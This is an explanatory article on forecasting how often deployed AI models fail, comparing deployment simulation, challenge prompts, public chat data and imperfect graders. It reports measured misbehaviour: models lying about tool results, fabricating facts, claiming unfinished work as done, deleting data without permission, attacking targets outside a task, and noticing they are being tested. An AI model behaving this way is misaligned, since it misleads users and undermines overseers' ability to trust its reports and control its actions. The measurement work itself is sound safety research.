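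Suppose a system gives 1,000,000 replies in 200,000 conversations with 20,000 users, and 100 of the replies are failures. The table gives the failure rate per 100,000 replies, conversations and users, first if the failures cluster in 40 conversations with 30 users, and then if each failure is in a different conversation with a different user.

| Denominator | Clustered failures | Scattered failures |
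|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10 | 10 |
| Conversations with at least one failure | 20 | 50 |
| Users with at least one failure | 150 | 500 |

The rate per reply is the same in both columns, so it is not enough to calculate the other two rates. A rate per user also needs a time period, as a disease risk does, because someone who uses the system for a year has more chances to see a failure than someone who uses it for a day.

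The estimate also depends on how the company draws its sample. Suppose half of all conversations have one reply, with a failure rate of 1 per 100,000 replies, and the other half have 19 replies, with a rate of 10 per 100,000. If the company samples replies at random, 95% of them come from the long conversations and the estimate is about 9.6 per 100,000. If it samples conversations at random and checks one reply in each, the estimate is 5.5 per 100,000.

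Williams and colleagues sample user messages and report failures per 100,000 replies. That works well for a chatbot, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program or editing a file, in one task. Ten failures per 100,000 replies would therefore mean something quite different for the agent.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
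2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers are not yet tracking.
4. Another model, the grader, checks each reply against a fixed description of each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

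The simulation covers only one reply, so it can miss failures that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, and nine concern behaviour such as inventing a tool's results.

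The sample excludes business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only the remaining traffic, and could be quite different at a hospital or a software company.

A model that detects a test could behave differently, and using real conversations also makes tests harder to detect. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

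### Predicting whether failures become more or less common

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. They covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

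| Change in the actual rate | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was wrong about only one of the larger changes. It predicted that sexual content from GPT-5.2 would become less common, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. For the smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing, but some of those changes were tiny. For example, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

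The simulation's advantage on larger changes comes from five cases, three of which involve extremist content, where every model scored 0% on the prompts. Without those three, the simulation was right in nine out of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 larger changes come from GPT-5.4, and the researchers analysed the other nine retrospectively.

### Predicting the rate itself

To turn a failure rate on Challenging Prompts into a forecast of the rate in deployment, Williams and colleagues had to fit a separate line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

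ln(rate in deployment) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β.

They then put GPT-5.4's result on the prompts into this equation. With only three points for each line, the fit can be poor. For hateful content, the three earlier models failed on 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the prompts, and in 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 of every 100,000 real replies. The best-fitting α is about 0.16, so halving a model's failure rate on the prompts would lower its forecast by only about 10%. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

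The researchers also tried a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Fit to Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
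| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The simulation did better than the fitted line in six of nine categories (one-sided p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than it seems because of when Williams and colleagues made and corrected the forecasts. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and froze a second set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the production results. They later corrected an error in their fitted lines, which made the lines more accurate. They therefore do not treat the final result as confirmatory. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts from before the release.

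The simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Fabricated facts worsened its score the most, because GPT-5.2's rate was much closer to the actual rate than the simulation's forecast was. The simulation's largest proportional error was for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and 35.2 occurred. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while GPT-5.2's rate was too low by a factor of about three.

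The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much. Selecting categories by the size of the change also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category selected.

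The 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 correlate at 0.91 with the actual rates on a log scale, and most are within a factor of two to five. The correlation partly reflects large, persistent differences between categories. Fabricated facts are dozens of times as common as extremist content with every model, so even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

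A forecast can fail because users' requests change or because the simulation differs from the real system. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. Any difference between GPT-5.4's real replies and the simulated ones in its own conversations comes from the simulation, because the conversations are from the same period. Any difference between the two sets of simulated replies comes from the change in conversations.

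Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had copied the production system perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, which they have since fixed.

Changes in use still matter. The typical category varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, for much the same reason that newer SEER rates improved the Gail model's totals, but a short period may miss seasonal patterns, such as students' requests for help before exams.

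Tools are a harder problem because when a model reads files or sends messages, its next step depends on what the tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the researchers are trying to predict, so they used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some services.

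To test the result, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge labeled the simulated continuation as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

### Forecasts since June 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast violation rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It also predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while harmful replies about mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

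To estimate these changes, OpenAI compared simulations of both models. If simulation halves the measured rate for both, the ratio between them is still correct, but an error that affects only the new model distorts it. OpenAI's significance test also did not correct for the number of categories examined.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated replies with its real ones. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure how realistic the simulation is, not forecast error, because the simulated and real replies came from the same period of use. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the greater attention to production traffic but noted that changes in method make many of the card's measurements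 incompatible with earlier ones.

In September, OpenAI used tasks as the denominator for GPT-6 Astra. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn for 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 tasks with Astra (0.063%) and 73 with Sol (0.135%). Astra's rate was 53% lower, with a rough 95% interval from 30% to 70% if the two sets of flags are treated as independent.

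The 0.063% rate does not apply to all tasks or to other companies. OpenAI chose tasks for which it could reconstruct the files, and it checked only the final turn, so misbehaviour earlier in a task did not count. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding every task in which either model showed this awareness gave almost the same reduction in serious flags, 57%. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

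Outside organisations have also tested Astra, but mostly in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment with apparent internet access. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, and in two of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. This change in instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30. Neither figure is a base rate, because nobody knows how often real users create either situation.

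### Public conversations instead of private ones

Researchers outside a company usually cannot see its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. This public dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats.

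Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply. They compared the resulting failure rates in 19 categories with the production rates in ChatGPT. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an estimate within that range could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

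In their own analysis of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimates had errors about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agentic work as in the other categories. In agentic work, a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps, and the six categories include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. One likely reason for the larger errors is that WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted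 of a single greeting.

Even so, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat conversations as it had in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that causes it, such as an arithmetic problem.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate, because companies rarely publish it. Without the reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty.

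Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. They had no production data from the other companies, so they could not check whether the ranking matches how often those models fail in use. Outside researchers can make a forecast from public data, but they can't tell how accurate it is until the company publishes its production rates.

### When the grader makes mistakes

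In deployment simulation, the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate after release. If it makes the same mistakes both times, the two numbers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a failure, and the grader flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of successes. In 100,000 replies, it would flag about 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 successes, so the measured failure rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

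| | Failures | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 9 | 100 | 109 |

The measured rate is 109 per 100,000, about 11 times the true rate. The grader's errors also make differences between models look smaller. If a new model fails twice as often, the grader flags 118 replies per 100,000 instead of 109, an apparent increase of only 8%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests, removes this error if the analyst knows how accurate the grader is. Write *s* for its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, and *f* for its false positive rate, the share of successes it flags. The share of all replies it flags is

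flagged share = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f).

This is the formula for finding π from the population's exposure frequency, with a flag in place of the exposure. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, the true rate.

It also has the same weakness, because a small error in *f* can overwhelm a small π. If the true false positive rate is 0.1% but the analyst assumes 0.09%, the corrected failure rate is 21 per 100,000, more than twice the true value. If the analyst assumes 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Checking 10,000 successes by hand would find only about ten false positives, leaving a standard error of about 35 per 100,000 in the corrected rate.

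It takes less work to have people review the 109 flagged replies. If they find nine real failures, the analyst divides nine by the sensitivity of 90% and gets 10 per 100,000, without needing to know *f*. The sensitivity is harder to measure, because the one failure the grader missed is among almost 99,900 unflagged replies. An enriched dataset can help by supplying hundreds of known failures to test the grader on, provided that the grader detects those about as easily as failures in ordinary use.

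Assuming a false positive rate of 0.1% would be too pessimistic for most of OpenAI's categories. In 15 of the 20, the grader flagged less than 0.1% of GPT-5.4's real replies, so its false positive rate there must also have been below 0.1%, apart from sampling error. But we can't tell from a low measured rate how many failures the grader missed. OpenAI also warns in its July card that its grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision.

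*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that an automatic check missed most defects in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, such as items in the basket that the customer had not ordered, and the check had caught none.

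This happened mainly because of the check's scoring and verdict rules, not its language model. The model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the scoring system had no category for errors in the basket or the order confirmation, so the model filed nearly all of those under "brand voice". The final verdict did not depend on the scores anyway, and a conversation could fail only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. A company that looked only at the verdicts would have seen a failure rate of zero.

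The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix that result, because with no flags it gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. If a check with 20% sensitivity and no false positives instead flagged 10% of conversations, the correction would give a true rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues present this kind of calculation as an illustration because they had measured the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of faulty conversations caught.

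The study covers one agent. Its test conversations deliberately included many difficult orders, so the check would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary use. Human review is also imperfect. When two people separately checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, but only eight conversations were flagged by both.

Accounting for uncertainty in the grader's accuracy can make the interval around the corrected rate very wide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, applies the same correction to answers graded by other models. It resamples both the answers and the human-labelled examples used to estimate how often the graders are wrong. For the model EuroLLM, the corrected share of authoritarian answers to one set of questions is 52%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%.

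### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a random sample of 100,000 replies contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 100,000, or 0.003%. The calculation is the same as for a red-team test without failures, but this limit applies to ordinary use because the replies come from it. Equivalently, Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

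At a rate of 0.003%, a service that gives 100 million replies a day would still produce 3,000 failures daily. The 0.003% limit holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only one in five, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.015% even when it finds no failures in 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each had to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20 for each kind, or a rate of 0.00286% in 700,000 conversations. This limit is almost the same as the one from the simple calculation for 100,000 replies,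 even though the sample was seven times as large.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The only evidence that it would have detected one is that it retrospectively detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

For much rarer failures, researchers could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues propose. Suppose a failure occurs in one reply in 10 million, and a classifier can pick out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, which account for 90% of the failures. In 100,000 replies from that group, researchers would expect nine failures. Multiplying that rate by the group's 0.1% share of traffic gives 0.9 failures per 10 million replies, close to the true rate of 1.

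The failure rate in the other 99.9% of traffic is harder to estimate. If the researchers also check 900,000 replies there and find no failures, the upper limit for that group is still about 33 per 10 million, far above the estimate for the risky group. To lower that limit to one per 10 million, they would need to check about 30 million replies, or have separate evidence that the classifier misses very few of the conversations that lead to failures.
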